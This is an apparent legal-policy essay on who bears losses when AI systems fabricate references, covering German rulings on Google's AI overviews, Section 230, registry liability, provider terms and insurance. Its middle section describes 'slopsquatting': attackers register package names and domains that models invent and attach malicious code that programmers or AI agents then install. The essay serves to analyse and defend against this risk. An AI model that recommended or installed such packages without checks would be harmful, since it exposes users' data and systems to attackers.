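In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial court's refusal to protect it under Section 230. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that the ruling will expose services to long and costly lawsuits. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes a similar criticism. The ruling makes it harder for a developer to end a misled user's claim early, but it may also delay the appeal decisions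 that would show whether such claims are worth bringing.

### European protection for hosts and search engines

The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act protects hosts more conditionally than Section 230 does. Under Article 6, a service that stores users' content is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. A court can still order the service to stop an infringement. This exemption fits an invented reference badly, because no user gave the reference to the developer to store.

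German courts have developed a similar rule for search engines. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine need not check web pages before listing them and must act only after somebody reports an obvious violation. The court reasoned that people could hardly use the internet without search engines, and that a search company normally has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists.

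### The Munich ruling on Google's AI overviews

On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, case 26 O 869/26) refused to extend this rule to AI overviews, the generated summaries that Google displays with its search results. The claimants were a publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary.

In January 2026, Google displayed overviews in response to searches for the shop's name together with the German word for "scam". Google's own autocomplete function had offered that word. The overviews began with "Yes" and went on to describe dubious business practices. They said, among other things, that the business:

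- lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge
- charged for services after telephone calls that had never taken place
- demanded more money from customers who had already paid
- changed its name to make identification difficult
- failed to unlock digital content that customers had bought.

They also falsely linked the publishers to other companies. The first source cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers. The article was real, so the source was misrepresented, not fabricated. Of the four outputs above, this was a summary that added false claims.

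#### Why the overviews were Google's own content

The judges pointed out that Google's system had answered the question in its own words, arranged the supposed warning signs under headings and recommended what customers should do, rather than simply listing pages. Google had chosen to offer the system and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

Most importantly, the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could have discovered this by comparing the overviews with those pages, without contacting anyone. The judges also thought AI overviews were far less necessary than search engines, since a list of links already lets people navigate the internet. Google also relied on a 2013 ruling that a search company must act on harmful autocomplete suggestions once it knows of them. The judges replied that overviews answer questions rather than suggest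 them, as autocomplete does.

Their last reason was that the publishers, who were the victims, could not sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, there might be nobody to hold responsible for a false claim that takes some investigation to disprove. A fabricated reference leaves its victim with the same problem, because there is no real author to sue.

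The court considered whether a company might have to check an AI overview only after somebody complains. It did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form, and a similar text had still appeared on 10 February. A rule requiring checks only after a complaint would help a business that finds a false description of itself, but would do little for a person who receives an invented study once and acts on it before discovering the truth.

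#### Why the links did not help Google

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users might be able to check but held that this does not normally excuse a false statement. They relied on German press law, under which a newspaper can be liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it. An AI overview is also complete in itself, and these overviews gave readers no sign that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

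This answers only an argument about authorship. A court dividing a reader's loss could still consider the reader's own carelessness and ask why they never opened the link.

#### The injunction and the appeal

The court ordered Google to pay 80% of the costs and not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The text had already disappeared, but the judges thought it might return. The publishers lost on two statements. According to PPC Land, one was that they worked with a debt collector, which the court did not consider damaging enough to make Google prove it true. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that Google said in June it would appeal.

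The publishers were the subject of the overviews, not readers misled by them. They obtained an interim injunction, a fast order to stop the statements, but no compensation. German law does not require proof of fault for such an order. A misled reader seeking damages for negligence would have to prove fault, and could not recover a purely financial loss under the general negligence rule.

### The other German rulings

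Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* describes three other German courts that have taken a similar approach to AI text under different laws. One of them, the Frankfurt Regional Court, accepted on 10 September 2025 that a false AI overview could in principle break competition law, but it dismissed a surgeon's claim because the overview in that case was not false. On 23 September 2025 another, the Hamburg Regional Court, applied the law on personality rights, which protects reputation, to a false statement that a chatbot had made up.

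The Hamm court then ruled against Aesthetify on 12 May 2026 and allowed an appeal. Vetrugno expects the Federal Court of Justice to take up the question on that appeal. The Federal Court's answer would carry far more weight than the regional rulings. However, the case concerns unfair competition by a business that deployed a chatbot, so the Federal Court could decide it without saying when a developer must compensate a user.

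### Losing immunity does not create liability

Immunity is a defence, so a claimant who defeats it still needs a ground to sue, such as negligence, breach of contract or a defective product. The *Bouck* investors overcame the Section 230 defence but still lost. The opponent in the fifth test case would probably lose too, for lack of a duty of care, even after proving that the developer's system was the sole author of the invented cases.

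Treating an answer as the developer's own content can give the developer another defence. The second part of *The Pipe, Not the Posts* raises the possibility that when content loses Section 230 protection because it is the platform's own, the First Amendment protects it as the platform's speech. The Munich court gave this kind of speech interest little weight. According to PPC Land, it reasoned that an opinion generated by an algorithm does not express anyone's conviction. *Winter* suggests that American courts may be more receptive.

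### The shop's invented refund rule

In the second test case, a shop's chatbot invents a refund rule and the customer loses $600. An American shop might argue that the rule came from another content provider, the model's developer. This argument has some basis, because Section 230 protects users of online services as well as providers. But the shop chose the chatbot, gave it instructions and presented its answers as customer service, so a court could fairly find the shop at least partly responsible. The customer could also avoid this dispute by suing for breach of contract, as the users in *Calise* did.

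The developer might in turn say that the answer only recombined what the shop and the customer had typed. If courts accepted both arguments, the invented rule would have no author, and the customer could not recover damages from anyone. The Munich judges rejected a similar gap in liability. The shop should still bear the $600.

### The same error from a real website

Now suppose a consumer-advice website wrongly says the shop gives refunds for 90 days, and a general assistant quotes the sentence with a link. This is the developer's best case for immunity in the United States, because the website wrote the false statement. The customer could seek compensation from the website, but it probably doesn't owe a duty of care to every reader who might lose money. The customer would therefore probably bear the $600 loss.

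If the website says that the 90 days apply only to faulty goods and the assistant leaves this out, the assistant has made a new false statement. The developer would probably lose its immunity for that statement, but this makes little difference to the customer, who would still need to show that the developer had a duty to prevent a purely financial loss. Immunity could matter much more to a patient with a bodily injury, who has a stronger basis for suing. Section 230 might bar the patient's negligence claim if the assistant had quoted a harmful dose from a real page, but probably not if it had invented the dose and the study behind it.

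The shop's own chatbot might also repeat the website's error. The shop would then have a better argument under Section 230 than if its chatbot had invented the rule, though this would not help against a contract claim. It would have no such argument if the error came from an old page on its own website, because the shop wrote that page. A German court might hold the shop responsible in either case, since the Hamm court treated a chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The Munich ruling does not settle what happens when a general assistant's summary accurately repeats a false page. The judges' main reason was that the claims appeared in none of the sources. That reason would not apply here, but the assistant would still have put the answer in its own words.

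## Registries and the names that assistants invent

Some registries let anyone claim an unused name, which can make an assistant's otherwise harmless error dangerous. If an assistant invents a software package, a stranger can register the name and attach harmful code to it, and a programmer who searches for the package may find the stranger's version. Strangers can't add cases to a case-law database, so a lawyer who searches one for an invented case finds nothing and learns that something is wrong.

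People use domain name registries and software package indexes both to look up names and to register new ones. A case-law database serves only for lookup, because strangers can't add judgments to it. Two of the most widely used package indexes are PyPI, which the non-profit Python Software Foundation runs for the programming language Python, and npm, which belongs to Microsoft's GitHub and serves JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish a package on either, and neither reviews first uploads. Security researchers call the registration of names that AI models invent "slopsquatting".

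### How often models invent package names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, carried out the first large study. They gave 16 models programming tasks, some taken from a question-and-answer site for programmers and some based on descriptions of popular packages. They then compared the package names in the resulting 576,000 code samples with lists of every package on PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% did not exist. The average share of nonexistent names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

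An attacker benefits only if a model gives the same invented name to other people. To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name never came back in 39% of cases, but it came back all ten times in 43%, so many invented names are predictable.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same tasks to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned did not exist, so they did no better than the best model of 2024. All five invented the same 104 names, so anyone who registered one of those names could reach customers of several developers. The models had no lookup tools, and the test did not include the leading models of late 2026. Small models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses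 Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some very small, invented 24.7% of Python package names on average.

Churilov found that people had registered only 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and that at least one of the resulting packages contained malicious code. Churilov did not inspect most of the packages, so some of the others may belong to researchers or genuine projects. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had carried malicious code before the registries removed it.

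### Invented web addresses

The same thing can happen with web addresses. For Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks sent 685,339 requests about 913 brands to two small models from 2025. They report that the answers contained about 250,000 unregistered domains. Their breakdown suggests far fewer, since only about 87,630 of the invented addresses had an unregistered main domain.

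In one case, the models produced a domain resembling a postal service's marketplace 23 days before a criminal registered it for a fake shop. This doesn't prove that the criminal got the name from a model, because people and models can arrive at the same plausible name independently. Another criminal had registered a false bank domain 11 months before the models produced it.

### Known incidents

Researchers have shown that people and software install packages whose names assistants invented. According to the security company Aikido, one researcher published a harmless package under an invented name and saw more than 30,000 downloads in three months, after Alibaba had copied the installation command into public instructions. In January 2026, an Aikido researcher registered an invented npm package name that AI agents were already trying to install.

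Other incidents came closer to causing harm. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes a campaign that created 1,525 empty projects. PyPI learned of it from a user whose AI model had recommended a non-existent project. Churchill's *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (2026) reports that an engineer at the software firm Softjourn nearly installed malicious code published under a name that an AI had invented. The firm requires staff to check AI-recommended packages by hand, and the engineer noticed that the package was a few days old and had almost no downloads.

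Loupia's *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (2026) reports a larger attack, in which someone published nearly 800 malicious npm packages within 48 hours. The packages had plausible names, but that doesn't establish that a model invented them. The OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026) mentions stolen login details but gives no amount. None of these accounts states how much money anyone lost, so the financial harm is unknown.

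### What a registry could do

A registry could block names that assistants often invent. PyPI already keeps a list of prohibited names. When Churilov sent PyPI an earlier list of more than 100 names that multiple models had invented, its security team replied that existing rules left 41 of them open to registration. A short list could cover many of the invented mentions, because the 104 names that all five models invented made up about 42% of those mentions in Churilov's test. But the list would need updating for new models, and genuine projects would lose the use of some names. In the Python forum discussion *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a programmer described registering likely names to keep attackers out. Critics objected that legitimate projects would then need the programmer's permission to use them, and suggested asking PyPI to prohibit the names instead.

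Checking every new package by hand would take far more work. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day (PyPI, *Incident Report*, 2026) and had one full-time safety employee (Hopper, *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*, 2026). If an automatic filter wrongly flagged 1% of 750 daily projects, staff would have about 2,700 false alarms a year to review, more than the roughly 2,000 malware reports PyPI handled in 2025. A narrower filter is more practical. PyPI already flags new names that resemble existing ones, and 54 of Churilov's 104 names differ from a registered package by one character.

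Delaying the installation of new packages is cheaper because it needs no extra staff. Some installation tools can refuse any package published within, say, the past three days, which gives researchers time to find malicious code. But the delay holds back urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception, and waiting doesn't help if nobody examines the package in those three days.

A registry that acts on reports makes few errors, but it can only act after a malicious package is published. According to PyPI (2025), staff dealt with 66% of that year's malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. They can quarantine a project, which stops people from installing it while staff investigate. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) says that administrators had quarantined about 140 projects since August and cleared only one. Even a fast response can come too late for many users. When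 attackers put malicious code into litellm, a real and popular package, PyPI quarantined it after about two and a half hours, but by then the harmful versions had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. Registries also need a way to receive reports, and Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted them from outside.

A registry can also help developers check names before their assistants recommend them. Both indexes already allow automatic lookups, and Churilov made 14,821 requests in two days without being refused. However, checking only whether a name exists can falsely reassure developers. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that researchers had listed as invented and found all four on PyPI. One belonged to a table-formatting tool last updated in 2012, not the PDF tool a user would have wanted. A useful service would also report a package's age, its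 publisher and any record of malicious code.

### Whether the registry is liable

An American programmer who sued a registry for careless screening would have trouble establishing a duty of care. The law seldom requires anyone to protect a person from someone else's crime unless the two have a special relationship, such as that between a hotel and its guest. In *Lockheed Martin v. Network Solutions* (1999), a trademark case, the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a domain registrar responsible for infringing names its customers had registered. The court reasoned that the registrar did not control or monitor how customers used the names.

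But voluntary screening could create a duty. Under section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who undertakes to protect another person's property can be liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness increases the risk of harm or the other person relies on the protection. PyPI makes reliance harder to prove by telling users to verify every package name themselves. If a court found a duty, reasonable care would hardly require one employee to inspect 750 projects a day, but ignoring a precise report for weeks would be much harder to defend.

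In the United States, Section 230 would probably defeat the claim anyway, because the attacker supplied the package and the claim would treat the registry as the package's publisher. In *Green v. America Online* (2003), a user complained that another user had sent him a program that disrupted his computer. The Third Circuit held that the program counted as "information" and that Section 230 protected AOL. *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), from the Fourth Circuit, applies this protection even to services that know about the harmful content. A registry that broke a specific promise to remove a package would have less protection.

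The European Union expects more of a registry that has received a report. Under its Digital Services Act, hosts must provide a way to report illegal content but don't have to monitor everything they store. A report counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality from it without detailed legal analysis, so a package index that then does nothing can lose its exemption from liability. The programmer would still need a claim under national law. The Act's recitals generally treat domain name registries as carriers of data, which can keep their exemption even if they don't act on reports. An unclaimed name contains nothing illegal, so these rules don't require any registry to block names in advance.

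PyPI is probably also outside the EU's strict product liability rules, because they exempt free software offered on open repositories without commercial activity. Npm's position is less certain because a commercial company owns it, but hosting a package does not by itself make a company its manufacturer.

### Databases that never held the reference

The operator of a case-law database or journal index owes nothing to someone misled by a reference it never held. The operator made no false statement, and the user did not rely on its records. If the user had searched them, the missing entry would have been a correct warning. A duty to prevent the error would require the operator to know what an unrelated company's assistant was telling people.

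The position changes if the database confirms an invented reference. An index that builds its entries automatically from the reference lists of published papers could do this, since many of those lists now contain non-existent studies. A subscriber to a paid citation-checking service who received a false confirmation could sue for breach of contract or negligent misrepresentation. Someone using a free index would have a weaker claim, especially for purely financial loss.

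The database can also omit a real case. A lawyer who drops a sound argument because of the omission might have a claim against the service if it had promised complete coverage. An honest statement of what the database covers should normally protect the service.

### Dividing the programmer's loss

In the fourth test case, a programmer installs a package whose name an assistant invented, and loses family photographs and client files. If the programmer used a coding tool that one company built on another company's model, five parties could share responsibility.

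| Party | What it could have done | Main obstacle to recovering from it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Not committed the crime | May be anonymous or have no money |
| Developer of the model | Designed it to check a package's existence, age and safety record | The programmer must prove fault or a defect |
| Deployer of the coding tool | Turned on such checks, or required approval before installation | It may not have controlled the settings |
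| Registry | Acted on a precise report | Section 230 or the EU hosting exemption |
| Programmer | Looked at the package's age and publisher | The programmer bears this share personally |

The attacker acted deliberately and should bear the whole loss if anyone can find them and make them pay. In practice, the dispute will usually be among the other parties.

Of these parties, the developer bears the most responsibility, because its model produced the name and researchers had documented the danger by 2024. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, access to a list of packages cut the average rate of invented Python names from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented names by monitoring a model's choice of names as it writes. But an assistant that recommends only existing packages could still recommend the attacker's package, so the developer should also check for warning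 signs such as a very recent publication date. In Europe, the programmer could also argue that a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective. The developer's share would be smaller if the name came from someone else's mistake, as in TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, where companies' documentation pointed to unclaimed names.

The programmer's share of the responsibility depends on what they did. Looking up the name was sensible, even though it gave false reassurance. A professional handling client files should also notice that a package is two days old, while a beginner may not know that this matters. If the tool installed the package automatically, the programmer had less chance to notice, so the developer and deployer bear more of the responsibility.

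Suppose the client files cost $20,000 to recreate, and a court finds the developer and deployer liable. The court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the attacker, 20% to the developer, 10% to the deployer and 10% to the programmer. The registry gets no share because nobody had reported the package. If each company pays only its own share and the attacker has disappeared, the programmer recovers $6,000.

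Some American courts would award much more. Under section 14 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts on apportionment, a defendant who should have protected someone from a particular deliberate wrong must also pay the wrongdoer's share. The two companies would then owe $18,000 between them. States differ on this rule, which matters more to the programmer than whether the developer's own share is 20% or 30%. The rule is also fairer here, because a stranger registering the name is exactly the danger the missing check would have guarded against.

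A court could divide any award for the photographs in the same way. Clients who owned some of the lost files could also sue the programmer, who would then have another reason to seek a contribution from the developer.

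## How contracts and insurance move the loss

Tort law, which includes negligence and product liability, decides who bears a loss when the parties have no agreement about it. Contracts can change that result. People accept terms of service when they sign up for an assistant, and a business accepts a longer agreement when it builds a chatbot on a developer's model. Under both, the leading developers' customers bear nearly all the risk of a false answer. Insurance can then shift the loss to an insurer in exchange for a premium.

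### The standard terms

The clauses that matter most to someone misled by a fabricated reference are the duty to check answers, the disclaimer of accuracy and the cap on damages.

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, users agree that they "must evaluate Output for accuracy". OpenAI does not promise that its services will be "accurate or error free", and it limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and the user's payments over the previous 12 months. In Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users agree not to rely on answers "without independently confirming their accuracy". Anthropic also disclaims accuracy, and its cap is $100 or six months of payments. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, Google's cap is $200 or 12 months of payments but does not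 apply to gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or deliberate misconduct.

Switching to another assistant would not protect users much. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the November 2025 terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat. None of the six providers promised accuracy, even to paying customers, and all made users responsible for the output.

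The business agreements are similar. In its Services Agreement of May 2025, OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible" for judging whether output is accurate, and caps each side's liability at what the customer paid over 12 months. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) shows that OpenAI kept these exceptions in the version dated 1 January 2026. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have the same 12-month cap without those exceptions. Both companies also exclude consequential damages, which are indirect losses from a breach, such as lost profits.

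Anthropic also requires any business that builds on its models to tell its users to check factual statements independently. Displaying this notice gives a shop a somewhat better defence when a customer relies on an invented refund rule, and a shop that leaves it out breaks its agreement with Anthropic.

### Indemnities for copyright but not for false answers

An indemnity is a promise to cover what someone else owes to a third party. The developers indemnify their business customers for output, but only against claims over intellectual property, such as copyright. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover business customers against claims that the output infringes such rights. Anthropic's business indemnity has the same limit, as does a Google clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. None of them covers a shop whose chatbot invents a refund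 rule or a law firm whose assistant invents a precedent.

One possible reason is that a developer can estimate its copyright risk from its own training data, but the cost of a false answer depends on what each customer does with it. An invented case may cost nothing in a student's essay but $50,000 in a court brief.

Customers give indemnities too. A business that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model must cover OpenAI against third-party claims related to that chatbot. If a shopper misled by a store's chatbot sued OpenAI and won $600, the store would have to reimburse OpenAI for the $600 and its legal costs. Anthropic's business customers give a narrower indemnity, which covers claims over data they supplied and over prohibited uses. It probably wouldn't cover a claim over a rule that the model invented.

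### What the shop and the law firm could recover

Suppose the shop in the second test case pays its customer $600 and then seeks the money from the developer. It has paid $200 a month for the model, so the cap is $2,400, well above its loss. But the developer never promised accurate answers. OpenAI promises its business customers only that the service will substantially match its documentation. The shop recovers nothing unless it can show that the developer broke this promise or is liable for negligence.

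The cap matters when the same error reaches many people. If 100 customers rely on the invented rule, the shop owes $60,000 but can recover at most $2,400 from the developer, or $24 per customer. It recovers nothing if the court classifies the refunds as consequential damages.

A lawyer who has paid a client $50,000 over an invented precedent is in a worse position. The prices in this table are examples.

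| Lawyer's arrangement | Payments that count | Most the lawyer could recover | Lawyer's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free account with OpenAI or Anthropic | $0 | $100 | $49,900 |
| Individual Anthropic plan at $20 a month | $120 over six months | $120 | $49,880 |
| Individual OpenAI plan at $20 a month | $240 over 12 months | $240 | $49,760 |
| Business plan for five lawyers at $30 each a month | $1,800 over 12 months | $1,800 | $48,200 |

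These are upper limits, and the lawyer would still have to prove a claim, so the likely recovery is zero in every row. The main exception is a firm on OpenAI's business terms that can prove gross negligence, because neither the cap nor the exclusion of consequential damages would then apply. A developer might be grossly negligent if it knew its legal tool often invented cases and switched off a working lookup, but it would not be if its lookup just missed a case occasionally.

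The programmer in the fourth test case faces another obstacle, because OpenAI's consumer terms and Anthropic's business terms both expressly exclude damages for lost data.

### Limits on what a contract can do

In the European Union, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties. Pandit and colleagues argue that AI companies' terms may fail this test because they make users responsible for output that users cannot control. This is a legal argument, not a court ruling, and it is weaker for fabricated references than for, say, copyright infringement, since a user can often look up a case or a study. But a user's ability to check doesn't justify limiting a careless developer's liability to $100.

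OpenAI already offers European consumers better terms. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, it promises "reasonable skill and care", sets no dollar cap on its liability to consumers, and lets them sue in their local courts. It accepts responsibility for loss that was reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up, even if it acted diligently. OpenAI could hardly call a false answer unforeseeable, because it warns users about false answers in the same document. However, the $100 cap still applies to business use, so a lawyer in Paris who drafts a brief on a personal account gets much less protection than a patient asking about medicine.

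Liability for bodily injury is harder to exclude by contract, whatever the jurisdiction. The EU's product liability rules override clauses that cap or exclude liability, and in the United Kingdom a business cannot exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. American courts enforce caps more readily, but generally don't let a seller disclaim strict product liability for bodily injury. A cap is therefore less likely to limit recovery of the patient's $40,000 than the client's $50,000, provided a court accepts that the assistant is a product.

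OpenAI's consumer terms also require American users to take most disputes to private arbitration, and they forbid class actions, in which many people sue together. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and can still take individual claims to a small claims court. Small claims court works for a $600 loss, but if thousands of people each lose $20, hardly any of them would sue alone.

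A contract doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. The lawyer's client and the opponent in the fifth test case have no agreement with the developer, so no cap applies to them. For the same reason, Nippon Life can seek more than $10 million from OpenAI even though the ChatGPT user it complains about had accepted OpenAI's terms. The absence of a cap often helps outsiders little, because someone outside the contract who has lost only money seldom has a good claim in tort.

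Even if the opponent won $30,000 from the developer, an indemnity clause might shift the loss back to the litigant. Anthropic's consumer terms require every user to cover claims arising from their use of the assistant. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations. A litigant without money could not pay, and a court might refuse to enforce the indemnity against a consumer.

### Whether sales claims could amount to fraud

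A developer or software vendor can't use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud. CMS's *LLM let you down?* starts from this rule and argues that customers might recover money from vendors that oversold their AI tools. Because fraud damages reverse the effect of the deception, a law firm that had paid $1,800 for a tool and $50,000 to a client might recover $51,800, instead of at most $1,800 under the contract's liability cap.

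The simplest case is an outright lie, such as a vendor telling a law firm that its software checks every citation against a case-law database when the vendor knows it doesn't. CMS expects such lies to be very hard to find. It thinks future claims will more often rely on implied representations, which are things a seller conveys without stating them. A vendor might play down known errors, leave an obvious misunderstanding uncorrected or recommend its tool for work the tool can't do. A customer could argue that the vendor, by doing so, implied that the tool was fit for legal research while knowing it was not.

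Investors have used the same argument against banks that sold them complex financial products under similarly protective contracts. It does not always succeed. CMS cites *Loreley v Credit Suisse* (2023), an English case in which a claim over mortgage-backed investments failed at trial.

A customer who sues an AI company for deceit would have to prove what the vendor knew, and a sales team may sincerely believe an exaggerated claim. Vague praise such as "our most reliable model" is hard to prove false. The customer must also have relied on the claim, which is harder to show if the product displayed a warning about errors, as it probably did. A lawyer who bought a tool in late 2026, after more than 2,000 rulings on invented citations, would struggle to persuade a judge that they believed it never invented cases. The lawyer would have a stronger case if the vendor had specifically promised that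 the software checks citations, because that would be a reason to think the vendor had solved the problem. In England, if the lawyer did believe the promise, their failure to check the citations would not reduce the award, because comparative fault is no defence to deceit there.

### Exclusions in general liability policies

Businesses usually buy general liability insurance against claims that they injured someone, damaged property or caused certain other harms, such as defamation. Until recently, these policies rarely mentioned AI. The law firm Fenwick compares this "silent" cover with the early years of cyber risk, before insurers began excluding hacking from ordinary policies and selling separate cover for it.

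In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A narrower form, CG 40 48, removes cover only for personal and advertising injury (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025). Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that ISO's parent company, Verisk, wrote the forms after insurers asked for a way to handle the new risk.

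AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American have also asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions. Berkley's "absolute" version would bar almost any claim connected with AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal, sees more and more insurers filing to use the ISO forms. A filing only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, so it does not show how many policies contain one.

These exclusions often make little difference when a reference is fabricated. General liability policies don't normally cover purely financial loss, so they already left out the shop's $600 and the client's $50,000. The standard wording also doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property, so the programmer's files aren't covered either. The exclusions matter most when somebody is hurt. If a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a harmful dose and a patient claims $40,000, an ordinary policy might pay, unless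 it excludes professional advice. With CG 40 47 attached, the pharmacy must pay the claim itself.

### Malpractice insurance and policies for AI errors

Lawyers need professional liability (malpractice) insurance for claims by clients. It typically covers careless legal work whatever tool the lawyer used, so an invented precedent should count as an ordinary mistake unless the policy excludes AI. If the lawyer in the first test case has a policy with a $10,000 deductible, the insurer pays $40,000 of the client's loss and the lawyer pays the rest. The lawyer also pays the $5,000 fine, because these policies commonly exclude fines and sanctions. With an exclusion as broad as Berkley's, the lawyer would owe the client's full $50,000 loss.

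Policies that expressly cover AI errors are still new. *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (Lerner, 2026) reported in April that the first notices of such cover were appearing. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It pays a business's legal costs and damages when a customer or another third party sues over an AI tool that performed worse than the insurer initially expected, so a single mistake is not enough. The German insurer Munich Re also backs AI companies' guarantees about how well their systems perform.

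Such cover suits fabricated references because anyone with a good list of real ones can measure how often a tool invents them. Suppose the insurer expects one invented rule in every 1,000 answers. If the rate rises to ten in 1,000, the shop may have a valid claim on its policy. If the rate stays at one, a customer who receives the invented rule still has a $600 claim against the shop, but the insurer owes the shop nothing. The policy therefore protects a business when its tool makes more errors than expected, but not against the occasional error of a tool that works as expected.

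### Who is left without cover

MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* warns that many small-business owners don't know their policies may now exclude AI. It gives the example of a five-person marketing firm that learns of the exclusion only when it asks its insurer to pay for a lawsuit. Even a business with suitable cover would usually have to pay a $600 claim itself, because the sum is likely to be below its deductible.

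Clients of uninsured lawyers may also have to bear the loss themselves. Most American states do not require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, and half of the law offices in Pfefferkorn's study of AI-tainted filings were solo practices. A client who wins $50,000 from an uninsured lawyer can collect it only from the lawyer's own assets. In England and Wales, solicitors must have insurance, and their regulator restricts what insurers may exclude.

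The opponent in the fifth test case has the least protection. A litigant without a lawyer has no malpractice policy, and ordinary household insurance is unlikely to cover court-ordered legal costs. Unless the opponent has insurance for its own legal expenses, it bears whatever part of the $30,000 the litigant can't pay.

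## Arguments about who ought to pay

Under present law, the person misled by a fabricated reference often bears the loss. Whether that is right depends on what liability is for. Writers on the subject mostly appeal to one of four principles: the loss should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, whoever profits from the risk, whoever can spread the loss, or whoever invited misplaced trust. Different principles can place the loss on different people in the same case.

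### Whoever can avoid the loss most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the total cost of accidents. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, divide that total into three parts: the harm and the cost of preventing it, the cost of spreading losses, and the cost of running the legal system. Calabresi proposed strict liability for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the least expense. Liability gives that party a reason to take every precaution that costs less than it saves.

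Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed in 1972 that courts should decide which party is better placed to weigh precautions against harm and act on the result. Under Learned Hand's test, courts do this weighing themselves. Unlike a patient using its assistant, a developer can measure how often its model invents references and what a lookup costs.

#### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant gives 10,000 answers, 1% of them contain a fabricated reference, and each user who acts on one loses $5,000. Checking an answer costs the user $10, mostly the value of their time, and catches every fabrication. An automatic lookup costs the developer $0.05 per answer and removes 90% of the fabrications.

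| Precaution | Cost of the precaution | Remaining losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Users check every answer | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| The developer runs the lookup | $500 | $50,000 | $50,500 |
| Both | $100,500 | $0 | $100,500 |

The lookup alone is the cheapest option, so the developer is the cheapest cost avoider. A $10 check by the user is worthwhile when each answer carries an expected loss of $50, but the lookup reduces that loss to $5. A court that then called the user careless for not checking would be demanding a precaution that costs more than the loss it prevents.

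Lawyers' mistakes can cost far more. If a mistake costs $100,000, the expected loss that remains after the lookup is $100 an answer, so a $10 check is worth paying for. Checking is worthwhile whenever more than $10,000 is at stake. A substantial lawsuit involves far more than that, so a brief is worth checking, but a $600 refund is not. Imposing the same duty to check on everyone is therefore hard to justify on grounds of cost.

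#### What the result depends on

The developer remains the cheapest avoider only if checking is fairly expensive for users. If a check costs $1, users can check all 10,000 answers for $10,000, which is better than using the lookup. A $1 check may be realistic for an American court case, which anyone can look up for free, but probably not for a medical study that the user has to find and read. The two precautions cost about the same if a check costs $5.05, or if the lookup removes only 80% of the fabrications. A lookup would remove far fewer in subjects that databases cover poorly, and the $0.05 doesn't include the harm of wrongly flagging real sources.

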